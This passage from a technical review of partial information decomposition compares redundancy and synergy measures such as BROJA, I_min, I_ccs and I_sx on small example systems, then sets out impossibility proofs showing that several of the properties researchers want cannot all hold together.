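| I_min and MMI | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| BROJA | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| I_ccs | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| I_sx | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 | −0.085, 0.585, 0.415 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
| I_dep | 0, 1, 0 | 0.189, 0.311, 0.689 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 |

Ince and Kolchinsky published many of these values, and the rest follow from the definitions.

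### The two-bit copy

The sources are two independent fair bits, and the target records both of them.

| X1 | X2 | Target | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 01 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | D |

When the target is a copy of two independent, uniform bits, co-information is zero, so redundancy equals synergy under every definition. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy because each source lowers the surprise of every outcome from 2 bits to 1. Harder and colleagues objected that the sources share no information and reveal different halves of the target. They proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy about a copy of two sources to equal I(X1;X2), which is zero for this system.

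Liardi and colleagues give an empirical case for the same intuition. Suppose two time series each depend strongly on their own past and hardly at all on each other. If the two past values are the sources and the joint present is the target, one would expect most of the information to be unique, and redundancy to grow as the series become more correlated.

Finn and Lizier replied that this intuition depends on writing the target as a pair. Relabelling its outcomes A, B, C and D changes no probability, but the target then has no halves for the sources to reveal. X1 separates A and B from C and D, while X2 separates A and C from B and D. If A occurs, X1 rules out C and D, and X2 rules out B and D. Each source doubles the probability of A, which is one bit of information, and I_PM counts the whole bit as redundant. I_sx counts only the information from ruling out D, the one outcome both sources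 exclude. Ruling out D raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

The reply rebuts one argument for zero redundancy but doesn't show that the redundancy is nonzero. BROJA, I_ccs and I_dep are unaffected by relabelling and still give zero. Under the new labels, knowing that the outcome is in {A, B} still doesn't help determine whether it is in {A, C}. One can therefore still argue for zero redundancy from the independence of the sources instead of the structure of the target.

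Chicharro resolves the conflict differently, as Liardi and colleagues describe. He keeps zero redundancy for independent sources and gives up relabelling invariance, because he thinks the meaning of the outcomes matters. This has a serious drawback, since the atoms could then depend on how a researcher writes down the data. Matthias and colleagues compare this to being sure a day is warm when the temperature is given in Celsius but unsure when it is given in Fahrenheit.

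### The identity property with correlated sources

When the target is a copy of the sources, co-information equals I(X1;X2), and so

S = R − I(X1;X2).

The identity property is therefore equivalent to requiring that a copy contain no synergy, and Matthias and colleagues prove that this also holds when there are additional sources. This is a good argument for the property, because a definition that assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy to the two-bit copy must also assign it 0.415 bits of synergy, even though each part of the target can be read from one source.

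Ince objects to the property when the sources are correlated. The linked coins, for example, match 80% of the time. When they match, each coin provides log2(0.4/0.25) = 0.678 bits about the other. When they differ, each provides log2(0.1/0.25) = −1.322 bits. The average is their mutual information, 0.278 bits. Ince regards the negative terms as a synergistic effect that a measure of redundancy should leave out. Leaving them out gives 0.8 × 0.678 = 0.542 bits, which is the I_ccs redundancy about a copy of the coins. Ince therefore proposed the independent identity property, which applies only to independent sources, where all these terms are zero.

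The definitions disagree widely about the copied coins:

| Definition | Redundancy in bits |
|---|---|
| Kolchinsky's measure | 0 |
| BROJA and I_dep | 0.278 |
| I_ccs | 0.542 |
| I_sx | 0.620 |
| I_min and MMI | 1 |

Matthias and colleagues reject the identity property as a universal requirement for a different reason, which is that it prescribes the answer for one special case and does not extend any property of mutual information. They also think its name is misleading, because a measure can violate it without mistaking equal amounts of information for the same information. For example, I_sx is based on the statement that at least one of the two observed values is correct, which has definite content and is informative in the two-bit copy.

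I_min can't be defended this way, because it doesn't measure what the sources have in common. So failing the identity property is only weak evidence against a definition until we know why it fails.

### The sum of two bits

SUM has the same independent bits as sources, but the target is their sum.

| X1 | X2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each source alone provides 0.5 bits and the pair provides 1.5, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.5 bits. Under BROJA, I_min and MMI, all the information that either source provides alone is redundant.

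Since the bits are independent, this redundancy must be what Harder and colleagues call mechanistic redundancy. Ince accepts such redundancy for the AND gate because when both inputs are 0, each alone determines the output. In SUM, a 0 still leaves two possible sums, and the other bit determines which one occurs. Ince finds it hard to see how two independent numbers could provide overlapping information about their sum.

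When both bits are 0, someone who has seen only X1 knows that the sum is 0 or 1, with even odds, and someone who has seen only X2 believes the same. If redundancy means that two sources support the same conclusion about the target, this is a clear case of it. I_ccs gives zero because the information from each bit adds up exactly to the information from both together, but two people can hold the same belief and still learn more by comparing what they saw.

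I_sx assigns 0.415 bits of redundancy when the input bits match. When they differ, it assigns −0.585 bits, because learning that X1 = 0 or X2 = 1 lowers the probability of a sum of 1 from 1/2 to 1/3. The average is −0.085 bits. I_dep gets its 0.189 bits from a comparison distribution in which the input bits match three quarters of the time, although they are independent in the data.

SUM is also the two-bit copy with the labels B and C merged. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy about the sum but none about the pair. This is a difficulty for BROJA because the pair determines the sum, so any information both sources provide about the sum would seem to be information about the pair as well. From the pair to the sum, I_dep also rises, from 0 to 0.189 bits, while I_ccs stays at 0 and I_min and MMI fall.

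A defender of BROJA can answer by appealing to decision problems. Neither source is better for betting on the sum, but X1 is better for betting on the first bit, and that bet is possible only if the target records the first bit. This answer is coherent, but it makes redundancy depend on how finely a researcher describes the target. Two components of a classifier could have redundant information about the predicted class but none about the full list of class probabilities.

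### Sources that take turns

The pointwise-unique system is Finn and Lizier's example of two sources that take turns showing the target. All four rows are equally likely.

| X1 | X2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each source provides 0.5 bits of information about the target, and the pair provides 1 bit. BROJA compares the data with a distribution in which both sources show the target half of the time and both are 0 the other half. The pair provides only 0.5 bits in that distribution, so BROJA counts the other 0.5 bits in the data as synergy. But this information can be obtained by reading whichever source is not 0, without combining two values. Having both sources helps because one of them is always informative, though most people would not call that cooperation.

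I_dep gives a halfway answer of 0.25 bits for every atom. In its comparison distribution, each source independently equals either the target or 0, so both are sometimes informative at once.

Dependence between the sources is a poor indicator of redundancy in this system. X1 and X2 share one bit of information because each reveals whether the other is 0, but that bit is useless for predicting the target. Goodwell and Kumar's rescaled redundancy rises from the bottom of the admissible range towards the top in proportion to I(X1;X2) divided by the smaller of the sources' entropies. That ratio is 1/1.5 here, and the dit documentation accordingly lists a redundancy of 0.333 bits. The measure assigns more redundancy when the sources are more dependent, although in this system the dependence prevents them from being informative at the same time.

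### A shared bit and an XOR bit

The two-bit copy is the first of Griffith and Koch's two circuits, and the last system is the second. In the table, the first digit is the shared bit, and the target's second digit is the XOR of the sources' second digits.

| X1 | X2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
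| 11 | 11 | 10 |

The Shannon values are 1, 1 and 2 bits, as in the two-bit copy. Van Santen and colleagues consider 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy the natural choice for such a system, because the shared bit and the parity bit are different bits. A definition at the bottom of the admissible range would give 0 bits for both.

BROJA, I_ccs and I_dep separate this system from the two-bit copy, whereas I_min, MMI and I_sx give the same atoms for both. I_PM also gives the same atoms for both, with 1 bit of redundancy in each. I_min does not separate them because each source provides 1 bit about every outcome in both systems. With I_sx, learning that at least one source has its observed value raises the probability of the actual outcome from 1/4 to 1/3 in both. However, the informative and misinformative parts of I_sx are 0.415 and 0 bits for the copy, and 1.415 and 1 bit for the shared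 bit plus XOR. A researcher could therefore tell the systems apart by reporting the two parts separately instead of only their difference.

I_ccs succeeds only because of its comparison distribution, not because it looks at single outcomes. Under the actual distribution, each source provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2 bits at every outcome of both systems, which would give zero overlap in both. In the system with the XOR relation, the maximum-entropy distribution that preserves all pairwise marginals removes that relation, so the two sources together provide only 1 bit and the overlap is 1 bit. In the two-bit copy, the target fixes both sources, so the pairwise marginals determine the whole distribution and the overlap remains zero.

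A similar system in dit, with an AND gate in place of the XOR, exposes a weakness in I_ccs. Alone, the gate has 0.104 bits of I_ccs redundancy, so one would expect 1.104 bits after adding an independent shared bit. I_ccs instead gives 0.811 bits of redundancy and no synergy. The shared bit adds 1 bit to every local term, which makes them all positive. The sign rule then excludes nothing, and I_ccs becomes equal to co-information. The 0.292 bits of synergy that I_ccs assigns to the gate alone disappear because of an unrelated signal. This matters for networks because many components carry a common signal alongside whatever else they compute.

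Ince also reports a larger test from Griffith and Koch, which adds one private bit per source to the shared bit and the XOR. The target contains all of them. The expected answer is 1 bit in each of the four atoms, and BROJA, I_ccs and I_dep all give it. I_min and MMI give 2 bits of redundancy and 2 of synergy, and I_sx gives 1.193 bits of each.

### Four choices behind the disagreements

The oldest of these disputes is whether sources are redundant when they provide the same amount of information or only when they provide the same information. Williams and Beer defended I_min with a system whose target is 0, 1 or 2. One source shows whether the target is 1. The other narrows the target to either "0 or 1" or "1 or 2", and can take either value when the target is 1. They counted 0.5 bits as redundant because each source reduces uncertainty about the outcomes 0 and 2. Ince answers that the sources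 reduce it by making different distinctions among the outcomes, and I_ccs and BROJA both give zero redundancy.

Definitions also differ on whether correlation between the sources should affect the decomposition. Ince tested this with binary variables, varying only the correlation between the sources and keeping each source's relation to the target fixed. Each source provides 0.007 bits about the target. Under BROJA, all of this information is redundant at every correlation. Under I_ccs, it shifts from unique to redundant as the correlation rises, as it did for Gaussian sources, and is half unique and half redundant when the sources are independent.

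A third choice is whether to determine redundancy outcome by outcome or on average. The three-outcome example from Williams and Beer isolates the effect of this choice, because the target determines both sources and BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs all work with the distribution of the data. BROJA and I_dep give 0.252 bits of redundancy, and I_ccs gives 0.390. The difference of 0.138 bits comes entirely from the outcome in which both sources are 0, where the sources provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. BROJA and I_dep subtract this excess from redundancy, while I_ccs counts it as synergy.

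The remaining choice is whether independent sources can share information through the mechanism. All the definitions in the table allow this for the AND gate, in amounts ranging from 0.082 to 0.311 bits. Taking the bottom of the admissible range as the redundancy excludes such sharing, because that value is zero whenever the sources are independent. Rescaled redundancy is also zero in that case.

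The definitions do not divide neatly into two groups because these choices can be combined in many ways. I_sx and I_ccs both evaluate single outcomes but give different results for the two-bit copy. BROJA and I_dep give the same result for the copy but differ on SUM.

### Camels and elephants

Some of the disagreement comes from two ways of picturing how sources relate to the target. In one, the sources produce the target, as the inputs of a logic gate determine its output. In the other, the target comes first and the sources observe it, as neurons respond to a stimulus. James and colleagues call the first picture the camel, after the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee, and the second the elephant, after the parable of blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. PID assumes neither picture. Kolchinsky points out that the words "source" and "target" don't imply a direction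 of cause and effect, and the joint probabilities don't specify one.

*Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* notes that whether BROJA appears to overstate redundancy depends on how one views the roles of source and target. BROJA describes each source by its channel from the target. This is natural when the sources are measurements of the target, since two instruments with the same accuracy seem interchangeable. It is much less natural to say that one source duplicates the other when the sources are independent inputs and the target is their sum.

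dit makes the two pictures precise with a problem from cryptography. The unique information of X1 is the rate at which someone who sees X1 and someone who sees the target can agree on a secret key, while an eavesdropper sees X2 and hears everything they say. In the camel version only the person with the source may speak, and in the elephant version only the person with the target.

In the pointwise-unique system, the secret key rate depends on who may speak. If the person with X1 may speak, she can announce the rounds in which her value is not 0. In those rounds she knows the target and the eavesdropper, who has X2, sees only a 0. She and her partner therefore gain a secret bit in half of the rounds, a rate of 0.5 bits per round. If only the person with the target may speak, the rate is zero. X1 and X2 have identical channels from the target, so the eavesdropper can find the key from X2 and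 the announcements by whatever method works with X1.

The same reasoning gives the rates for the other systems, in bits.

| System | Unique to each source, camel | Unique to each source, elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pointwise-unique | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 0 | 0 |
| AND gate | 0.311 | 0 |

The elephant rates equal the unique information under BROJA on all five systems. The camel rates equal the unique information under I_ccs on the first four, but not on the AND gate, where I_ccs gives 0.208 bits. When the sources are independent, the eavesdropper starts with no knowledge of X1, so the key can use all the information X1 provides about the target. The camel version therefore allows no mechanistic redundancy.

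Neither version is a finished definition. dit includes a warning that the elephant rates can give an inconsistent PID, in which the two unique atoms imply different amounts of redundancy. It has no such warning for the camel rates, but key rates are hard to compute outside simple cases like these.

When the sources are attention heads in a neural network, the target can be a later activation that the heads help produce, or a property of the input that they carry information about, such as the language of a text. A researcher who switches from one kind of target to the other may therefore have reason to use a different definition for the same heads.

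## Proofs that the desired properties cannot all hold

Every definition so far lacks some property that its critics want, and several proofs show that no definition can have all of these properties. Matthias and colleagues compare such proofs to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Once researchers know that certain properties conflict, they can stop looking for a definition that combines them and decide which one to give up.

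### Three bits that have to fit into two

Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that the identity property conflicts with non-negativity when there are three or more sources. The conflict arises, for example, when X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is their XOR, and the target is a copy of all three.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
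| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

Each of the three sources provides 1 bit about the target, but together they provide only 2 bits, because any two of them determine the third. Their separate contributions add up to 3 bits, so some of the information must be redundant.

To make this exact, add up I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) and I(X3;Y). The sum contains each atom once for every source that provides it alone, while the joint information contains each atom once. Let A12 be the atom at {1}{2}, A123 the atom at {1}{2}{3}, and N the total of all the atoms that no single source provides. Subtracting the joint information from the sum gives

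3 − 2 = A12 + A13 + A23 + 2·A123 − N.

If no atom is negative, at least one of the four A terms must be positive, so at least two of the sources have positive redundancy.

X1 and X2 are independent, so by the independent identity property their redundancy about the pair (X1,X2) is zero. The target is that same pair under other labels, with 00 becoming 000, 01 becoming 011, 10 becoming 101 and 11 becoming 110. By relabelling invariance, the redundancy of X1 and X2 about the target is therefore also zero. The same argument works for the other two pairs, since any two of the three bits are independent and determine the third. All the pairwise redundancies are zero, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

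I_min and MMI avoid the contradiction by violating the independent identity property. They count 1 bit as available from every source and the other bit as available from any two sources together. A definition that keeps the independent identity property and relabelling invariance must give a negative atom here. The redundancy of X1 and X2 is A12 + A123, and likewise for the other pairs. The two properties make all three redundancies zero, which turns the equation above into A123 + N = −1. BROJA satisfies both properties for two sources, so the values it gives for pairs already force a negative atom, and it has no non-negative extension to the full lattice.

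The proof given here, from Matthias and colleagues, assumes less than the original by Rauh and colleagues. The original used the identity property for groups of sources and relied on relabelling invariance without stating it. Matthias and colleagues need the identity property only for independent single sources. They also show that monotonicity follows from non-negativity, so it need not be assumed separately, and that adding more sources to the three never removes the conflict. Any two of the three properties can hold together. With only two sources, all three properties can hold, as they do for BROJA.

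Liardi and colleagues suggest that the example is difficult because the three sources are dependent only when taken together. Any two are independent, yet any two determine the third, which is impossible with only two sources. They report that Rauh describes the result as one bit of redundant information that is not shared and therefore has no proper place on the lattice.

### The chain rule in two orders

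Many targets have parts. The future state of a system has several components, and a stimulus has several features. Mutual information allows researchers to handle such a target in steps, and the target chain rule would extend this to redundancy:

R about (Y1,Y2) = R about Y1 + R about Y2 given Y1.

One calculates the last term by applying the definition separately to the cases with each value of Y1 and averaging the results. Liardi and colleagues say that many researchers consider this rule the "holy grail" of PID.

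Matthias and colleagues prove that it conflicts with non-negativity and relabelling invariance, even with two sources. The sources are two independent fair bits, Z is their XOR, and the target is the pair (X1,Z). Suppose we start with X1:

- Redundancy about X1: X2 is independent of X1 and provides no information about it, so the top of the admissible range is 0.
- Redundancy about Z given X1: X1 is now a constant and provides nothing more, so the top of the range is again 0.

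The total is 0 bits. Now suppose we start with Z:

- Redundancy about Z: neither source provides any information about Z by itself, so the redundancy is 0.
- Redundancy about X1 given Z: the sources are equal if Z is 0 and opposite if Z is 1. Either way, each source determines X1 and so provides 1 bit, and the pair also provides 1 bit. The bottom of the admissible range is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

The total is now at least 1 bit. But (X1,Z) and (Z,X1) are the same target with its components reordered, so relabelling invariance requires the same redundancy for both.

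The two orders give different totals because learning part of the target changes how the sources relate to each other. Learning Z makes two independent sources perfect copies or perfect opposites of each other, while learning X1 makes one of them constant. Mutual information gives the same total in either order because it concerns one source at a time, regardless of what that source has in common with another.

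I_PM and I_sx do satisfy the chain rule, and the example shows how. The table gives redundancy in bits.

| Definition | About Z | About X1 given Z | Total | About X1 | About Z given X1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative PID | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I_ccs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I_PM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I_sx | −0.585 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |

I_PM and I_sx get equal totals because they assign redundancy to X1 and an unrelated coin flip. The negative redundancy that I_sx gives for XOR also contributes to its total. The totals, 1 bit for I_PM and 0.415 bits for I_sx, match the measures' values for the two-bit copy because (X1,Z) is the two-bit copy with new labels.

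I_ccs has negative atoms too, but still fails. The reason is that the proof needs much less than non-negativity. Matthias and colleagues show that two requirements are enough:

- A source that has no information about the target has no redundancy with any other source.
- If two sources each determine the target, all of the target's entropy is redundant.

I_ccs meets both requirements, so it can't satisfy the chain rule. Any measure that does satisfy it must violate one of the two, and either is hard to give up because both are close to the ordinary meaning of redundancy.

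### The same conflict without non-negative atoms

Liardi and colleagues reach the same contradiction from the chain rule and the Williams and Beer axioms alone. Those axioms bound redundancy between zero and the information of the weaker source, which gives all the zeros in the argument. For the remaining step, they use the part of monotonicity that allows removing a source if another source in the collection is a function of it. Given Z, each source is a function of the other, so X2 can be removed. This leaves the redundancy of X1 with itself, which is its mutual information with the target, 1 bit. They assume that the order of the target's components doesn't matter.

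This version covers definitions that have well-behaved redundancy but can produce negative synergy. It also uses only the axioms the lattice is based on, so a critic can't attribute the result to the identity property or the complexity of the three-source lattice.

Finn and Lizier published a related result in 2018, with the same sources and target, but they included the identity property among their assumptions and saw the conflict as evidence against it. Matthias and colleagues show that the conflict remains without that assumption, because non-negativity and the chain rule together imply the identity property. When the target is a copy of both sources, the chain rule splits the redundancy into the redundancy about X1 plus the redundancy about X2 given X1. Non-negativity forces the first term to equal I(X1;X2), because X1 is itself one of the sources. The second term is zero, because X1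 is constant once it is given. The sum is therefore I(X1;X2), as the identity property requires.

The same conflict arises if a definition begins with synergy or unique information instead of redundancy. If redundancy obeys the chain rule, so does every atom, because the atoms are fixed sums and differences of redundancies. Conversely, if every atom obeys the chain rule, so does redundancy.

### Two systems with the same atoms

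Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, draw a more radical conclusion from the three-bit example and argue that we should not expect the atoms to add up to the total. Each source's bit is also available from the other two sources together, so it seems natural to place 1 bit at each of {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, but that makes 3 bits in a system that has only 2. In their view, the sum counts a single XOR relation three times, once for each bit that the other two determine.

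When the target is a copy of all three sources, a modified sum gives the correct total. It adds the atoms of only the ten collections that contain at least one single source, then subtracts one of the three atoms of the form {1}{23}, which are always equal in this scheme. For the XOR example, this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

To show that no such repair works in general, they compare the example with a second system that has three separate XOR relations. Let a1, a2 and a3 be three bits in which the third is the XOR of two independent fair bits, and let b1 to b3 and c1 to c3 be two more sets of the same kind, independent of the first. The sources and the target are

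X1 = (a1,b1,c1), X2 = (a2,b2,c2), X3 = (a3,b3,c3), Y = (a1,b2,c3).

The target is three independent bits, so the total is 3 bits. X1 contains a1, and X2 and X3 together also determine it, which puts 1 bit at {1}{23}. Likewise, b2 puts 1 bit at {2}{13} and c3 puts 1 bit at {3}{12}. The single XOR example has the same atoms, but its total is 2 bits. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no fixed selection of atoms can add up to the total information in every system. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) make the stronger claim that no function of the atoms can recover the total.

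The argument builds on a lemma about the single XOR example, whose stated assumptions are the Williams and Beer axioms and the independent identity property. Liardi and colleagues found that the proof also needs non-negative atoms. The proof goes from atoms worth 3 bits to a total of at least 3 bits, which follows only if none of the remaining atoms is negative. If the remaining atoms sum to −1 bit, the total is 2 bits and there is no contradiction. Möbius inversion guarantees such a correction for any redundancy function. With non-negativity added as an assumption, the lemma is the same as the result of Rauh and colleagues.

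The comparison of the two systems has similar gaps. In the single XOR example, X2 and X3 together determine everything, and on that basis the 2025 proof treats every atom outside the information they provide as zero. The usual equations only require those atoms to sum to zero, so positive and negative atoms could cancel. The proof also obtains the atoms of the larger system by adding those of its three independent parts. This assumes additivity, which is not among the theorem's stated properties and which several definitions violate. Under any definition that keeps Williams and Beer's equations, the two systems must differ in at least one atom, because their totals differ. The comparison is therefore best read as an argument against requiring non-negativity, additivity and the independent identity property together, not as a proof that every lattice-based decomposition fails.

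### What the 19 measures satisfy

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about twenty properties and proved many of the results in their table for the first time. All 19 satisfy relabelling invariance, symmetry and self-redundancy. None satisfies strong symmetry, which would allow the target to be swapped with a source without changing the measure's value. BROJA satisfies the most properties (16) and I_ccs the fewest (5). These counts are a poor guide to quality, because some properties imply others and a few matter much more than the rest.

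They then grouped the measures by how similar their properties are. The first division separates the three pointwise measures, whose redundancy can be negative, from all the others. The next separates two measures that violate monotonicity although their redundancy is never negative, the two-source formula of Lyu and colleagues and a measure by James and colleagues based on maximum entropy. The form of the formula that Lyu and colleagues give in 2026 has the same redundancy as the maximum-entropy measure, so the count of 19 somewhat overstates the variety.

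A third group contains Kolchinsky's redundancy and two earlier measures by Griffith and co-workers, which are also based on finding a common part of the sources. They are monotonic but can produce negative atoms in Williams and Beer's equations. Most of the remaining measures have non-negative atoms for two sources. They differ in whether they satisfy the fixed-pairs assumption and whether their atoms stay non-negative with more sources. Besides I_min and MMI, only a measure by Mages and colleagues keeps its atoms non-negative with more than two sources. It compares how useful the sources are for decisions about each outcome of the target.

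The table shows the properties involved in the proofs. "Undefined" means that the measure gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

| Measures | Monotonic | Non-negative, two sources | Non-negative, three or more | Independent identity | Chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, MMI, Mages and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| BROJA, Harder and colleagues, Venkatesh and Schamberg | yes | yes | undefined | yes | no |
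| I_dep, rescaled redundancy | yes | yes | undefined | yes | no |
| Kolchinsky, Griffith and co-workers | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Lyu and colleagues, maximum entropy | no | no | undefined | yes | no |
| I_ccs | no | no | no | yes | no |
| I_PM, I_sx | no | no | no | no | yes |

Both conflicts appear among these measures. Those that stay non-negative with three or more sources all fail the independent identity property, and the two that satisfy the chain rule are not monotonic.

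### Which combinations remain

Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to find the largest sets of properties that contain no known conflict. Each case has 20 properties to choose from.

| Case | Properties to give up | Properties left |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, Williams and Beer axioms | Chain rule | 19 |
| More sources, Williams and Beer axioms | Chain rule, non-negativity | 18 |
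| More sources, Williams and Beer axioms | Chain rule, strong symmetry, relabelling invariance | 17 |
| More sources, Williams and Beer axioms | Chain rule, strong symmetry, both identity properties | 16 |
| More sources, no monotonicity | Both forms of monotonicity, non-negativity | 17 |

The prover uses only the theorems it was given, so a set's presence on this list means only that nobody has yet ruled it out. No existing measure has all the properties in any one of these sets, so Liardi and colleagues suspect there are more conflicts to find.

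One proof uses the AND gate with independent, uniform inputs. Target monotonicity requires that redundancy never fall when the target gains detail. The output is a function of the two inputs, so target monotonicity and relabelling invariance together imply that redundancy about the output can't exceed redundancy about the pair of inputs. The independent identity property sets redundancy about the pair to zero, so redundancy about the output must also be zero. But some definitions, such as BROJA, give a source zero unique information exactly when it ranks at or below the other in the Blackwell order. The two inputs have identical channels to the output, so under this Blackwell property neither has unique information, and all 0.311 bits that each carries about the output must be redundant. The four properties therefore can't all hold. The set of 19 properties for two sources includes all four,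 so no definition can satisfy the whole set.

Part of this argument was already known. If redundancy is never negative, target monotonicity and the independent identity property together imply that independent sources have no redundancy about any function of themselves, which rules out mechanistic redundancy. Anyone who wants both properties must then agree with Griffith and Koch that the AND gate has no redundancy.

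Proofs in this area can also be wrong. Liardi and colleagues note that an earlier paper claimed that non-negativity and target monotonicity conflict, but MMI satisfies both.

### Ways out and their costs

The target chain rule is the property most often given up, and 17 of the 19 measures don't satisfy it. BROJA has a clear meaning in terms of decisions, and Matthias and colleagues accept that such a meaning may matter more than the rule. But without the rule, one can't analyse a target in pieces and add up the results. BROJA gives zero redundancy for the target (X1,Z), while a researcher who first decomposed the information about Z, and then the information about X1 given Z, would find 1 bit. The same could happen to someone who studies what two network components encode about one feature of a text, then about a second feature with the first held fixed. The results would depend on the order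 of the features and wouldn't establish what the components encode about both features together.

Dropping the identity property resolves only the conflict that arises with three or more sources. Bertschinger and colleagues argued that the property need not hold if redundancy means knowledge that several agents share, and I_sx follows that idea. I_min and MMI also drop the property, and they are the main options for keeping atoms non-negative with any number of sources. The drawback is that a target that merely repeats its sources contains synergy, as already seen with the two-bit copy.

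Allowing negative atoms also resolves the three-source conflict, but it revives the dispute over what they mean. Matthias and colleagues extend the defence of I_sx on XOR to the unique atoms. Each input adds information that exactly cancels the effect of the misleading shared statement, and I_sx counts this correction as unique information. The explanation is consistent, but a researcher who finds 0.585 bits of unique information in a component can't tell from that number whether the component alone carries any information about the target.

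Chicharro would let the decomposition depend on labels. According to Liardi and colleagues, he gives up invariance under one kind of relabelling, in which the target becomes a copy of the sources. The proof for three sources needs this invariance, so the conflict disappears without it. He also attributes negative atoms to relabelling invariance in systems where the target and the sources determine each other.

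Keeping the chain rule in this way makes the atoms depend on the order in which the target's components appear. Matthias and colleagues construct such a definition by applying I_min to each component in turn, given the earlier ones, and adding up the atoms. It is non-negative and satisfies both the chain rule and the identity property. When the target is (X1,Z), it gives each source 1 bit of unique information, but when the target is (Z,X1), it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. In a neural network the problem would go beyond order, since one can describe a layer's activations along many sets of axes without losing information. If the atoms depend on how the target is described, a change of axes could turn unique information into synergy.

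Kolchinsky resolves the conflict by dropping the inclusion-exclusion rule, and gives the three-bit example as a reason. There is no redundancy between any of the sources in that example, so the rule gives a union information of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits, more than the 2 bits in the system. Liardi and colleagues answer that this excess is a contradiction only if atoms can't be negative, so one could equally well keep the rule and accept a negative atom.

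Matthias and colleagues object more strongly. They argue that X2 either does or does not also provide each piece of information that X1 provides about the target, so if redundancy and unique information don't add up to I(X1;Y), at least one of them is misnamed. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to report what share of the information is redundant, because shares require a fixed total. Dropping inclusion-exclusion also doesn't preserve the chain rule, since the proof from the Williams and Beer axioms never uses it.

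A more modest change is to ask for a less detailed decomposition. Ay and colleagues proposed a different lattice that merges several of the redundancy atoms, which reconciles non-negativity with the identity property. This may be enough for a study that needs only a few broad categories.

### Limits of the proofs

Most applications of PID use two sources and treat the target as a single variable, so neither conflict affects them directly. This may be why researchers have used PID for years without settling these questions. The first conflict becomes relevant when a study adds a third source, and the chain-rule conflict when it treats the target as a combination of several variables.

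All the counterexamples are also discrete. They show that no definition can have the conflicting properties for every discrete system, so no definition that covers both discrete and continuous systems can have them either. Matthias and colleagues leave open whether a definition restricted to continuous variables, or to some other limited class of systems, could have all the properties. The three-source example has no direct counterpart for jointly Gaussian variables, because if every pair of them is independent, then all of them are independent together, and two can never determine a third.

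## Comparisons on random distributions and recorded neurons

Small systems like the AND gate are useful because the definitions disagree on them, but for the same reason they don't show how large the disagreement usually is. Random distributions and real recordings give a better idea. To compare results across systems, Van Santen and colleagues place the definitions on a common scale. They call the smaller of redundancy and synergy the overlap, δ, so that

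R = max(0, C) + δ

S = max(0, −C) + δ.

A definition's position is its overlap divided by the width of the admissible range, so 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 is the top. On the AND gate, I_dep is at 0.26, I_ccs at 0.33, and BROJA, I_min and MMI at 1. I_PM is at 1.80, above the range.

Some definitions always come in the same order when ranked by redundancy, from I_dep (the lowest) to BROJA to MMI, with I_min and the measure of Harder and colleagues between BROJA and MMI. Van Santen and colleagues trace this order to a form that I_dep, BROJA and MMI share, in which redundancy is the largest co-information in a set of comparison distributions. From one definition to the next, these distributions have to match less of the data, so the set grows and its largest co-information cannot decrease. The pointwise definitions have no guaranteed place in the order.

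### Hi-Fi, the bottom of the range

Hi-Fi began as a method for judging how important each input is for predicting a target. It compares what a source provides by itself with what it adds for someone who already has other sources. The largest drop counts as redundancy, the largest rise as synergy, and the smallest value as unique information. With two sources there is only one comparison to make, so

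U1 = min{I(X1;Y), I(X1;Y|X2)}

R = max(0, C)

S = max(0, −C).

This is the bottom of the admissible range. Hi-Fi satisfies the Williams and Beer axioms and the identity property for two sources. It violates the fixed-pairs assumption, and it can assign unique information to a source even when the other source ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order.

Hi-Fi's weakness is that its redundancy and synergy cannot both be nonzero. In the system with a shared bit and an XOR bit, both are zero and each source gets 1 bit of unique information, although the only bit either source provides by itself is the one they share.

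Van Santen and colleagues propose a repair, the pairwise-reference PID, which sets redundancy to max(0, C_pair). Because Q_pair lacks the XOR relation, the repaired measure gives the expected 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy. On the AND gate, it gives the same result as Hi-Fi.

With more than two sources, Hi-Fi compares each source with every group of the others, and the results may not fit together. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, with

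X1 = (a,b), X2 = a, X3 = c, Y = (a, b XOR c).

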